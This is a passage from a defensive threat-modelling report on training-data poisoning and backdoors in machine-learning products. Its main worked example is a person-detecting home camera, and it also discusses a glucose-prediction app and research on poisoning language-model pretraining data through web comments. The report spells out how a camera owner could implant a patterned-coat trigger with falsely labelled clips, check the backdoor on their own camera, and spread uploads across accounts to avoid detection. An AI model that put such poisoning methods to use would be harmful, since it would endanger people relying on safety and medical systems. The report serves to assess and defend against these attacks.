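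This is a form of clean-label poisoning, since the attacker controls the example but not its label. It may well be too weak to hide a person wearing the coat, because the model would also have to ignore the face and legs. But the assessor can't dismiss the route just because all the labels are correct.

#### The sensor and its link

An attacker who opens the camera might disconnect the image sensor and feed in a prepared video. The usual controls are to authenticate the sensor and protect its connection to the processor. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a design that does both and signs the image inside a protected part of the chip, giving the recipient evidence of the image's whole path through the hardware. The design would stop the prepared video, unless the attacker played it on a screen in front of the camera.

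Many products also take readings from another company's devices. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) studies one such product, an app for people with diabetes. A glucose monitor sends readings to the patient's phone over Bluetooth. A model on a cloud server predicts the patient's glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app uses the prediction to suggest an insulin dose. In the paper's scenario, an attacker breaks into the Bluetooth link and raises the readings, so the app recommends insulin the patient does not need, and the resulting overdose could be fatal.

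The experiment covered only part of this scenario. Elnawawy and colleagues relied on earlier exploits for the Bluetooth break-in. They used recorded data from six patients and substituted a published model for the commercial app's model, which is secret. They altered the monitor's readings and counted how often the model predicted high glucose when the true level was normal. With the threshold for fasting patients, this happened in 67.4 per cent of cases for the patient least affected by the attack and in all cases for the patient most affected. With the higher threshold used after meals, the figures for the same two patients were 44.2 and 97.9 per cent.

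This attack altered the inputs to a finished model and left its weights unchanged, so the predictions would have recovered soon after the attacker stopped. The result also depends less on machine learning than it might seem, because the altered readings had to lie in the high range and a formula written by hand would probably have failed on them too.

An attacker can use the same path to reach training data if the product stores the readings and later retrains on them. Elnawawy and colleagues note that many medical systems do retrain periodically on recent patient data. They think the danger is greatest in hospitals and diagnostic centres, where an attacker who controls shared equipment for long enough can alter many patients' records. A glucose model would be especially exposed because nobody labels its training data by hand. Each training example consists of past readings, and its label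 is the reading that followed 30 or 60 minutes later. Both come from the same monitor, so an attacker who controls the Bluetooth link controls both. If the maker trains a separate model for each patient, one compromised link could be enough to corrupt that patient's model, whereas training one model on all patients' data would dilute the false readings. Fixing the Bluetooth fault would stop new false readings but would not remove the effect of earlier ones from a model already trained on them.

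Manufacturers often overlook connected equipment. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, examined the summaries that makers of medical devices containing machine learning file with the US regulator. For more than 65 per cent of the devices, the summary described either no security assessment method or an inadequate one. They also judged 11 of 15 devices vulnerable to false data from connected equipment, again at the input of the finished model.

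Some of the same researchers have built a tool, *SAMD*, to find these paths (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It starts from a diagram of the device and everything connected to it. It identifies the technologies in use from the device's documents, searches a public database for known vulnerabilities in them, and asks a language model which ones would let an attacker inject false data. The model then writes out an attack in five stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient. On five medical devices, the tool selected 57 vulnerabilities, and a manual review confirmed 36 of them. Two other language models rated the attack descriptions 95.3 per cent accurate on average. That average gives each device equal weight, but the device with the lowest score, 76.5 per cent, had almost half of the attacks. Weighted by number of attacks, the average is about 89 per cent.

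The longest run took a little over three minutes, so a tool like this could save an assessor a lot of work on the sensor and its link. But SAMD covers only inputs to finished models. An assessor could try adding the training store to the diagram, but the tool would still search for known software faults, and vulnerability databases don't cover mistakes such as an owner mislabelling a clip.

#### Owner feedback

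The conventional controls on label corrections are the owner's login and the format check, and a false correction passes both. The maker can't simply discard corrections that contradict the model, because it collects feedback to get those corrections. An honest owner might report that a detected "person" was a coat, and an attacker might report that a detected friend in a patterned coat was nobody. Both corrections change the label from "person" to "no person".

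*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends securing user feedback to the same standards as training data. This is sound advice, and many makers probably treat feedback as a customer-service matter. However, most of the practices in the guidance are hashes, signatures, encryption and access controls, which protect a user's correction whether or not it is true.

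#### The fleet upload interface

The upload interface on the maker's servers accepts clips from all the cameras. Device certificates keep out machines that the maker did not build, and rate limits keep any one sender from overloading the service. An attacker who extracts the key from their own camera can get past the certificate check and send files from a script. The attacker in the example doesn't need to, because the camera uploads whatever it films.

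Rate limits matter more here, but engineers usually set them based on server capacity. An account that uploads 1,000 clips a month averages one every 43 minutes, which is a negligible load for a server. A per-account limit also doesn't stop one person from uploading more through several accounts.

#### Labelling staff

A labelling contractor's staff work under contract, log in individually and see only the clips assigned to them. The NSA guidance also recommends a digital signature from whoever makes each change to the data. These measures stop workers from altering other people's batches and show afterwards who drew which box, but they don't stop a worker from drawing the wrong box on an assigned clip. They also don't show whether an error was deliberate, since a tired worker also misses people in patterned clothing.

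#### Public datasets

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from the original sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some of the domains in these lists had expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and serve a different picture from the old address, while the caption stays the same. They called this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and later users see different data at the same address.

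"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a 2022 check of every domain in ten datasets. Expired domains hosted 0.29 per cent of the images in LAION-2B-en, a list of 2.3 billion images published that year, and 6.48 per cent of those in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of any of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year. For $1,000, the share was at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent, depending on the dataset, according to the paper's text, and slightly lower according to its table. Even new datasets were vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1 per cent of its images were on domains for sale for less than $1,000 in total, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had expired in that time.

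Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They bought six domains from each list, returned an error message to every request for an image, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. In one dataset they found a single domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures, which were advertisements.

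Their second attack, frontrunning, exploits datasets that copy a website at predictable times. Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. A vandal who edits the article just before then gets the edit into the copy, even if a moderator removes it from the live site minutes later. The researchers estimated that this could work for 6.5 per cent of articles, leaving aside bans and limits on editing. A camera maker that retrains on a fixed date gives its contributors a similar opportunity, because staff have the least time to examine clips that arrive just before the cut-off.

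These measurements are now out of date, and some of the gaps have closed. Six of the datasets have since published a hash for each image, and the most popular download tool can check these hashes. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes when Carlini and colleagues revised it. According to CADE's summary, *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners warns of both attacks.

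Checking hashes is the right conventional control here, but it can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, presumably because many sites had resized or re-encoded their pictures. A maker that rejected every mismatch would keep a third of the dataset. As with the owners' clips, hashes also cannot detect poison that was there from the start.

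More recent work shows that an attacker may not have to own a website at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments posted under web pages, which can end up in the text that language models train on. They split the attacker's chance of success into three stages. Of some 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. When they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of these pages, 71.9 per cent of the comments survived the extraction of plain text. Of the resulting documents, 5.5 per cent passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. The product is

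0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 per cent of pages. To get 250 poisoned documents into a training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible for automated commenting software. Advertisements, the other route that Graf and colleagues tested, failed because their text does not appear in what the crawler saves.

The percentages apply to text, not to images of people, but the method carries over better. An assessor can estimate separately how likely an attacker is to place an item, how likely the maker is to collect it and how likely it is to survive filtering. This prevents the common mistake of rating a route as open because placing an item is easy.

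#### Pre-trained models

When the camera maker downloads its starting network, it can compare hashes, check the publisher's signature and scan the file for hostile code. These controls work well against someone who replaces the file on the download server. They don't show whether the publisher trained the network on poisoned data, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights that no malware scanner will detect. An attacker who poisoned the publisher's data by buying an expired domain could therefore affect the camera even if its maker never downloaded a public dataset.

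The NSA guidance advises users to obtain assurances about a network's training data and to consider requiring formal certification that the provider's system is free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certification considerably, because a provider that has never checked for poisoned data could truthfully sign it. A certificate is still useful if it lists the data sources, because the assessor can then examine them like any other public dataset.

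#### Federated learning updates

The example camera does not use federated learning. In a product that does, the maker can authenticate each device that sends weight updates and encrypt the connection. The maker can also require attestation, which is cryptographic proof that the device is running approved software. Attestation makes it much harder for an attacker to send an arbitrary update. But a camera that passes attestation will still compute a poisoned update if its owner stages scenes and mislabels them.

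Protecting owners' privacy can also prevent the maker from inspecting a suspicious update. The NSA guidance lists federated learning among its privacy measures and recommends combining it with secure multi-party computation, which lets parties compute a joint result without revealing their own contributions. If the maker combines the updates this way, its server can read only the total.

### Adapting data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

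Security teams usually look for entry points on a data-flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes and data stores, with arrows for the data moving between them. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. An ordinary diagram of the camera system would have one trust boundary, between the owner's home and the maker's servers. The clip store, the labels and the training program would all be on the trusted side.

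The assessor then goes through the diagram, checking for each of the six STRIDE threat types. An assessor who applies STRIDE unmodified to the camera finds real problems, but does not find the example attack under any of the six types.

| Threat type | What the pass finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A thief uses an owner's password, or a computer imitates a camera | An attacker who uses their own account and camera |
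| Tampering (altering data) | An intruder edits clips in transit or in the store | A label that was false when the owner entered it |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | An owner denies an upload and the maker has no log | A log that names the sender but not the models trained on the clip |
| Information disclosure | An outsider watches private clips | A leaked test report that tells an attacker which patterns the detector handles badly |
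| Denial of service | A flood of requests stops the upload service | A detector that runs normally but does not report certain people |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining extra rights) | An owner's account acquires administrator rights | An ordinary account that affects 200,000 cameras without gaining any rights |

An experienced assessor could stretch STRIDE's "tampering" category to cover false labels. Elnawawy and colleagues object that STRIDE puts every manipulation of data in that category without explaining how it happens, and that it ignores connected equipment. The first objection is fair, though the assessor supplies the missing explanation when writing the attack paths in a TARA. The second seems to be more about how people draw the diagram, since an assessor can include connected equipment such as a glucose monitor.

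*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) adapts the checklist by starting from the ways each data asset can fail. Labelled data fails when someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. Validation data is more fragile, because a single altered item may make the measured error jump and stop training too early. The assessor connects each failure to a security property, such as integrity, then connects that property to a STRIDE threat.

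Their case study shows why this helps. A European renewable energy company collects sensor readings at its power stations to predict equipment failures. A data logger at each site signs the readings and sends them to the company's platform, which labels them and passes them on for training. Mauri and Damiani divided tampering with the training data into injecting false items and flipping the labels of real ones. They ruled out injection because the loggers sign the data, but they could not rule out label flipping because the labels are added after signing. The owner's correction in the camera example also comes after the signature.

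The first branch may have been ruled out too quickly. The readings travel from the sensors to the logger before they are signed, so an attacker who tampered with a sensor or its cable would get a valid signature on a false reading.

Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI defines integrity as protection against changes or additions by "unauthorized third parties", which leaves out account holders, as does the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement on data integrity. STRIDE-AI's list of failures does cover them, because it includes false items regardless of who added them. An assessor should therefore work from the failures and use properties such as integrity to sort them.

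Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) tells reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and whoever provides it. For the camera, this means drawing a new trust boundary immediately before the training program, even though the same company owns both the clip store and the program. Clips, labels and the pre-trained network all cross this boundary, and the assessor has to justify trusting each separately.

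In real incidents, attackers have used evasion much more often than poisoning, so the record doesn't support Marshall and colleagues' claim that poisoning is the greatest security threat in machine learning. The claim is still a useful working assumption at this stage, because it determines only which arrows to examine. The assessor can give an unlikely attack a low rating later.

The guidance also compares poisoning to attacks that security engineers already know. It compares targeted poisoning to a computer with a hidden malicious program that stays on the network, and rates it critical. It compares indiscriminate poisoning to a denial-of-service attack by a logged-in user, and rates it one level lower. The comparison with a logged-in user fits the camera, where even the targeted attack starts from a valid account.

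Most of the guidance consists of questions for a design review, and some are awkward for the camera maker to answer. One question is who can contribute to the training data. For the camera maker, that includes 50,000 account holders and an unknown number of people whose pictures the publisher of the pre-trained network collected. Another is whether the maker could trace a problem to the point where it entered the dataset. It can do this only as far back as its records of the data's origin go.

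## Describing the attackers

Once assessors know where data enters training, they decide who might use each route. Product security specialists usually sort attackers into tiers, from people who make careless mistakes up to state intelligence services. Designers use the tier to decide how strong a protection has to be, so that the maker of a garden sprinkler doesn't pay for defences against a foreign government.

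### The four security levels of IEC 62443

A widely used ranking of attackers comes from IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial automation, such as the controllers that run pumps and production lines. Each of its four security levels corresponds to an attacker with certain means, resources, skills and motivation.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
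| 1 | None; the violation is casual or accidental | One person | None | None; it is a mistake | A careless user |
| 2 | Simple | Low; one person working alone | Generic | Low | Cybercriminal or lone hacker |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate; a group of hackers | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate | Political activist or terrorist |
| 4 | Sophisticated, sustained over a campaign | Extended; teams from several disciplines | Specific to industrial control systems | High | State |

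The descriptions of typical attackers for levels 2 to 4 come from *IEC 62443 Standard*, a summary by the manufacturer Schneider Electric, and are not the standard's own wording. They are useful but slightly misleading, because some criminal gangs have far more money and motivation than level 2 allows.

Level 1 does not cover deliberate attacks, according to *Should ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 Be the Minimum for COTS Components?*, a blog post from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards. At level 2, a component must tell individual users apart, prove its identity to the system it joins and verify where its communications come from. It must also protect its test interfaces and give more assurance that its code came from a trusted source and that nobody has tampered with it.

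IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the series on components, defines only capability levels (IEC, 2019). These cover seven areas: identification and authentication, control of use, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability of resources. The claim that a product is "at level 2" therefore means only that it has the functions level 2 requires, which is less than buyers might suppose. It doesn't mean that the product has withstood a test by a level 2 attacker. This part of the standard also doesn't cover the level a plant needs, or the level it reaches once engineers have installed and configured everything.

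These levels may soon matter more under European law. According to the German standards body DIN, a planned amendment will align the component requirements with the Cyber Resilience Act so that the EU can cite the standard under the Act. The catalogue entry for CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) lists the publication date as August 2027, four months before the Act's main obligations start.

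### How machine-learning security describes an attacker

Machine-learning researchers describe what an attacker wants, knows, and can read or alter. They rarely consider how rich or skilled the attacker is. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) contains unusually detailed lists of all three attributes they do describe.

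They name three goals: tampering with the system's outputs, making the system unusable, and extracting private information. Their eight kinds of knowledge range from complete knowledge of the training pipeline to a general idea of the task, such as knowing that a camera detects people. In between come knowledge of the model, the training settings, the algorithm, the training data, the raw data, and the data's statistical properties. The list of access has eleven items:

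- the whole pipeline, the model itself, or the model's predictions;
- the raw data, the training set, its labels, or the validation data;
- a substitute dataset that resembles the training set;
- the ability to query the model and see its scores, or to query it and see only its decisions;
- the ability to manipulate what a sensor records, for instance by placing an object in front of a camera.

Bitton and colleagues then state what each known attack requires. All eight of their poisoning techniques require the ability to write to the training data. Four also require complete knowledge of the pipeline, because the attacker calculates the poison by solving one optimisation problem inside another. If D is the clean training data, P the poisoned examples and T the inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, the attacker looks for the P that makes

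L(T, θ*(P)) as large as possible, where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).

The inner problem is ordinary training on data that includes the poison. In the outer problem, the attacker adjusts the poison so that the trained model has a high loss on a set of examples, T. To damage the model in general, the attacker uses ordinary clean examples as T. The other four techniques do the same calculation on a substitute model, which the attacker trains on similar data in the hope that the poison will also work on the real model. This requires only general knowledge of the task and the data.

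In these terms, the attacker in the camera example wants to tamper with outputs and knows only the task. They can write their own raw clips and labels, control what the sensor sees, and query the model's decisions. The ability to query is easy to overlook, but it lets them test the backdoor before going near anyone else's house. After each monthly update, they can put on the patterned coat, walk past their own camera and see whether an alert arrives.

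The lists have two weaknesses for describing attackers. First, none of the eight poisoning techniques matches the example attack, which involves no calculation. An assessor relying on them would conclude that the attacker needs at least a substitute dataset and the ability to train a model on it, and so would overestimate the attack's difficulty. Second, "access to training data" covers both reading a dataset and adding to it. The Intel method treats these separately.

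*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes attackers purely by position. An attacker can be someone in the supply chain, someone who sends ordinary requests to a deployed service, or an insider with authorised access to data. The framework does not estimate intent, and it assumes that an attacker in the right position can keep trying. The camera owner falls between the last two positions, because they send ordinary requests like any outside user, but those requests add data to the training set, which only the insider can do in this scheme.

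### Why tiers misjudge poisoning

The camera attacker has simple means, low resources and generic skills, which puts them at about level 2 on the IEC scale. A camera with every level 2 function would still upload the attacker's clips, since the user, the device and the software are all genuine. Higher levels strengthen protection in the same seven areas, none of which covers whether a training label is true, so a level 4 rating would not give the camera's maker a comfortable margin against this attacker.

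Suppose one person owns a camera and can use the app, but has no technical skills. Another is an experienced intruder with no camera and no account. The owner can send 1,000 falsely labelled clips this month. The intruder would have to steal an owner's password, break into the clip store or tamper with the pre-trained network. The intruder could also buy a camera and get the same upload rights as the owner, but their skills would then contribute nothing.

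An attacker in the right position still needs the maker to accept enough data. If the maker accepted only 20 clips a month from each account, sending 1,000 clips in a month would take 50 accounts. At €100 a camera and one camera per account, that would cost €5,000. The attacker's resources would then matter again, but for buying cameras rather than hiring experts. Neither the IEC levels nor the lists from Bitton and colleagues record how much data an attacker can supply.

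The same bias affects any feasibility rating that assigns points for the attacker's expertise and equipment, as the ISO/IEC 18045 scheme does. Such a scheme correctly rates an attack path that needs neither as easy, but only if the assessor has thought of that path. An assessor who pictures attackers as hackers of varying ability may never consider that an ordinary customer could be one.

There is still a good case for keeping the tiers. Many routes to the training data require a breach, such as taking over a data engineer's account, replacing the pre-trained network on its publisher's server, or altering the finished weights just before the maker signs them. Skill and money largely determine who can carry out these breaches. A patient, well-funded organisation can also get someone hired at the labelling contractor.

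Skill can also matter on routes that need no breach. Anyone who watches the unskilled owner's clips can spot the poison, because they show a person walking past but are labelled "nobody". An attacker who can solve the optimisation problem above may be able to make poison with correct labels. If the maker started reviewing owners' corrections by hand, it would probably stop the unskilled owner but might miss the skilled attacker. The attacker's skill therefore matters more as the maker's checks improve, and dropping the tiers would hide this.

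### The camera's attackers

The assessor can fix the ranking by adding a column for the data each attacker can supply or change without breaking in. The table below includes this column for the camera, with an estimate of the data's volume. It assumes that the reseller controls 200 accounts, set up for customers who never changed the passwords, and that the contractor's 40 workers share the standing collection equally. The security levels are judgements.

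| Attacker | Security level | Data access without a breach | Volume | What more skill or money would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 2 | Own clips and their labels | 1,000 clips a month, 0.1 per cent of the training set | More accounts; poison with correct labels |
| Reseller of many accounts | 2 | Clips and labels on 200 accounts | 800 clips a month at the average owner's rate; 200,000 at 1,000 per account | Software to run the accounts and vary the clips |
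| Labelling contractor, one worker | 2 | Labels on assigned clips, but not the clips themselves | 20,000 labels, 2 per cent of the training set | Use of colleagues' logins |
| Publisher of a dataset used for the pre-trained network | 2 or 3 | Every image and label in its own dataset | None of the maker's 1,000,000 clips; an unknown share of the network's original data | Poison that survives the maker's own training |
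| Insider, a data engineer | 2 or 3 | All clips and labels, the validation set and the records of origin | 1,000,000 clips | Better concealment |
| State service | 4 | The same as any owner, after buying a camera | The same as an owner or reseller | Any other position in the table, by bribery, recruitment or a break-in |

The state service has by far the highest security level, but it starts with the same data access as an ordinary customer. The data engineer starts with far more access than anyone else. The access column shows where attackers start, and the security level indicates which other positions they could reach. The assessor should therefore start from access and volume when a route needs no breach, while the security level is the better guide when a breach is required.

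Upload volume per account can mislead. If each of the reseller's 200 accounts uploads four clips a month, none looks different from the average owner's account. Together they supply 800 clips, nearly as many as the single owner who uploads 1,000 and stands out immediately.

The contractor's worker handles 20 times as many clips as that owner but has less choice over what they contain. Suppose the worker wants the detector to miss people in high-visibility jackets, who appear in 1 per cent of the standing collection, or 8,000 clips. The worker would be assigned about 200 of these and could mislabel them all, but colleagues would correctly label the other 7,800, which would help train the model to detect such people. The owner can avoid this problem by choosing a pattern that no other clip contains. A manager at the contractor who could change the labelling instructions for everyone would be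 more dangerous than either.

### Evidence on who attacks

#### How research compares with practice

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how many systems meet the conditions that published attacks assume. Of the respondents, 71.6 per cent said their training data was not accessible, and 6.6 per cent said it was public. Only 4.7 per cent reported that outsiders could both access the training data and supply inputs to the finished model, which a backdoor attack requires.

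These figures probably understate the exposure of connected products, because the questionnaire grouped clients with employees as having access "within a company" rather than counting them as third parties. The camera maker could truthfully answer that no third party could reach its training data, even though 50,000 customers add to it.

Training data that outsiders cannot access can still come from public sources. Among respondents with inaccessible training data, 47.1 per cent used no public data, but at least 42 per cent used some, and 17.4 per cent took more than half of their data from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1 per cent fine-tuned third-party models, so the dataset publisher in the table above is relevant to many companies besides the camera maker.

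Grosse and colleagues also compared the survey with the published attacks. In an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data and the other three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10 to 30 per cent and 12 altered less than 10 per cent. Few survey respondents took 10 to 30 per cent of their data from public sources, and most took either very little or a great deal.

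The conclusion that research often assumes too capable an attacker seems right for the camera. Ten per cent of its training set would be 100,000 clips, or half of what owners upload in a month. A reseller could supply these through 100 accounts uploading 1,000 clips each, but one owner uploading 1,000 clips would supply only a hundredth of them. An assessor therefore can't use a success rate from one of these papers as evidence of what one owner could do.

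#### What practitioners have encountered

An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners about actual attacks. Of these, 24 said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems, but when asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning. The rest described data breaches or other conventional attacks, or gave too little information to tell.

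Three of the five cases were evasion. Two of these involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. The other two cases were poisoning. One respondent said only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other reported that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort".

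The labelling case fits the contractor row of the table closely. The workers needed no hacking skills or money, and their employer had given them access to the labels. An assessor going through a list of hackers, activists and states would not think of their motive, which was fear of losing their jobs.

The two cases among 139 responses can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen, because the researchers recruited people through personal contacts and online communities, and respondents could report only what they had noticed. The most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant, which 14 respondents gave, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Keeping outsiders away from the data would not have protected the company whose partner's staff sabotaged the labels.

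#### Real attacks and demonstrations

Published lists of incidents often mix attacks with experiments. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. The incidents include the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the misleading files sent to VirusTotal. The table below applies the same distinction to a wider set of cases.

| Case | Who supplied the data | Access they used | Status |
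|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Members of the public | Ordinary conversation | Real attack |
| Gmail's spam classifier | Spammers | Reporting millions of spam emails as "not spam" | Real attack |
| VirusTotal | An unidentified submitter | Ordinary file submission | Real attack |
| Sabotaged labels | A partner company's staff | Their assigned work | Real attack, reported anonymously in the 2022 survey |
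| Systems retrained to give false outputs | Unknown | Unknown | Reported in the same survey without details |
| Malware classifier skewed by one common family of malware | Nobody in particular | A badly configured filter | Accident, reported in the same survey |
| Poisoning during a penetration test | Security testers | Unknown | Demonstration, reported in the same survey |
| Expired domains in image datasets | Carlini and colleagues | Domains they had bought | Demonstration; the researchers served no false images |

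In all four real attacks with a known route, the attackers used access that the system already gave them, so they didn't have to break in. This supports the access column, but it is weak evidence that attackers avoid breaches, because attacks of this kind are the most likely to be discovered. Thousands of people saw what Tay wrote, but if a skilled intruder altered a training set and the resulting backdoor affected only a few inputs, the victim might never find out.

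### Whether skill still separates the tiers

The IEC levels are based on the assumption that sophisticated means are scarce, so that only a well-organised group or a state has them. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using software meant for authorised security testing, in which AI agents look for and exploit weaknesses. They combine it with cheap open models or with resold access to commercial ones. Compared with human attackers, these agents work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run.

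Both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most popular of these tools, according to an FBI warning that Martin cites. An assessor can therefore no longer infer much about attackers from the tool they use. A person working alone (level 2 on the IEC scale) can now search a company's servers about as systematically as a team could.

However, the NCSC also said that the weaknesses under attack were not new and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The activity is also noisy, so it is easy to detect, although future tools may be quieter. On this evidence, exploiting known weaknesses no longer takes much skill, but finding new ones or staying hidden still seems to take expertise.

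Even that may not last. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the test contained no planted flaw. How much such models help an attacker of modest means depends on who can use them and at what price.

The reported attacks were break-ins and did not involve training data, so they are relevant mainly to the camera's breach routes. The NCSC warns that AI can now take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. If such a key opened the clip store, an attacker with little skill would gain the data engineer's position. The assessor should therefore not rate a breach route as hard just because it used to take a skilled intruder. The owner's route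 changes less because it never required much skill, though an AI agent might make it easier to run hundreds of accounts.

AI probably affects motivation least of the four attributes in the IEC levels. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The camera maker can probably go some years without revising its judgements about who would want to hide from a camera. It should review much more often, perhaps with every monthly release, who has the skill to break in.

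## Estimating how much poisoned data an attack needs

One owner of the example camera can supply 1,000 clips a month, and one worker at the labelling contractor can change 20,000 labels. To judge whether either amount is enough, the assessor needs to know how much poisoned data an attack takes. Researchers usually express this as a poisoned share, the percentage of the training set that the attacker controls. For each share, they measure the attack success rate, which is how often the model gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. They also measure ordinary accuracy, which is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger.

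Published attacks poison from less than a thousandth of one per cent to more than 30 per cent of the training data, so an assessor who uses a published figure has to know what causes the difference. The same applies when the figure comes from the tool that Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) present in *FRAME*, which looks one up automatically when it calculates risk scores.

### What the amount depends on

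The attacker's goal probably matters most. Training looks for weights that make the average loss small. If k of the n training examples are poisoned, that average is

(1 − k/n) × (average loss on clean examples) + (k/n) × (average loss on poisoned examples).

An attacker who wants to make the model worse overall has to supply examples that contradict the clean ones. No weights fit both, so the result depends on the poisoned share of the training data, k/n. A backdoor need not contradict the clean examples, because they don't contain the trigger. A flexible enough model can fit both, and the share may then matter less than how often the trigger appears during training.

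Experiments on general damage agree with the first half of this argument. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

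Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

The constants C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so no single curve fits every case. If a were 2, cutting the poisoned share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the damage a hundredfold. If a were 0.5, the same cut would reduce it only about threefold. In both cases, the attacker has to add poisoned data in proportion to the size of the dataset to do the same damage.

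The amount of poisoned data needed also depends on whether the attacker controls the labels. The camera owner can put the false association directly in a label, whereas a clean-label attack usually takes more calculation and sometimes more access. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes one clean-label attack, meant to lower overall accuracy, that works only if the attacker controls the entire training set.

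The training method can determine whether an attack works at all. In another clean-label attack, the poisoned examples look like one class to a person but resemble the attacker's target image in the model's internal representation. Cinà and colleagues point out that this works only if the victim fine-tunes the last part of a pre-trained model and keeps the earlier layers fixed, because updating those layers removes the resemblance. A camera maker that retrains every layer each month would be safe from this attack, but an owner could still poison the model by supplying false labels.

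Some kinds of model are much more vulnerable to poisoning than others. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, in which a single poisoned example raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15 and 20 per cent. The attacker had to know the training data, the validation data and the settings.

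### BadNets

The backdoor research that followed the 2017 patch attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker in that paper is either a company that trains the model for a customer or a publisher whose pre-trained model the customer downloads. This attacker controls all the data, labels and training settings, and only has to deliver a model that passes the customer's tests.

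Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, using a bright pixel or small pattern in the corner as the trigger. The attack worked when backdoored images made up 10 per cent of the training set. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images. In some runs they had to adjust the training settings for training to converge, which a camera owner could not do.

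Gu and colleagues then attacked a traffic-sign detector trained on 8,612 American road images. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The detectors backdoored with these triggers classified 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 per cent of the marked stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 90.0 per cent without a backdoor and 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent with one. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell more sharply, from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, so a maker that tested each type of sign separately would have had a better chance of noticing the attack. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

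Gu and colleagues give the poisoned share of the training data for the digits but not for the traffic signs. Their traffic-sign experiment therefore shows that such a backdoor is possible, but an assessor cannot use it to estimate how much poisoned data the attack needs. The 10 per cent figure applies only to the digits, though people sometimes quote it for both.

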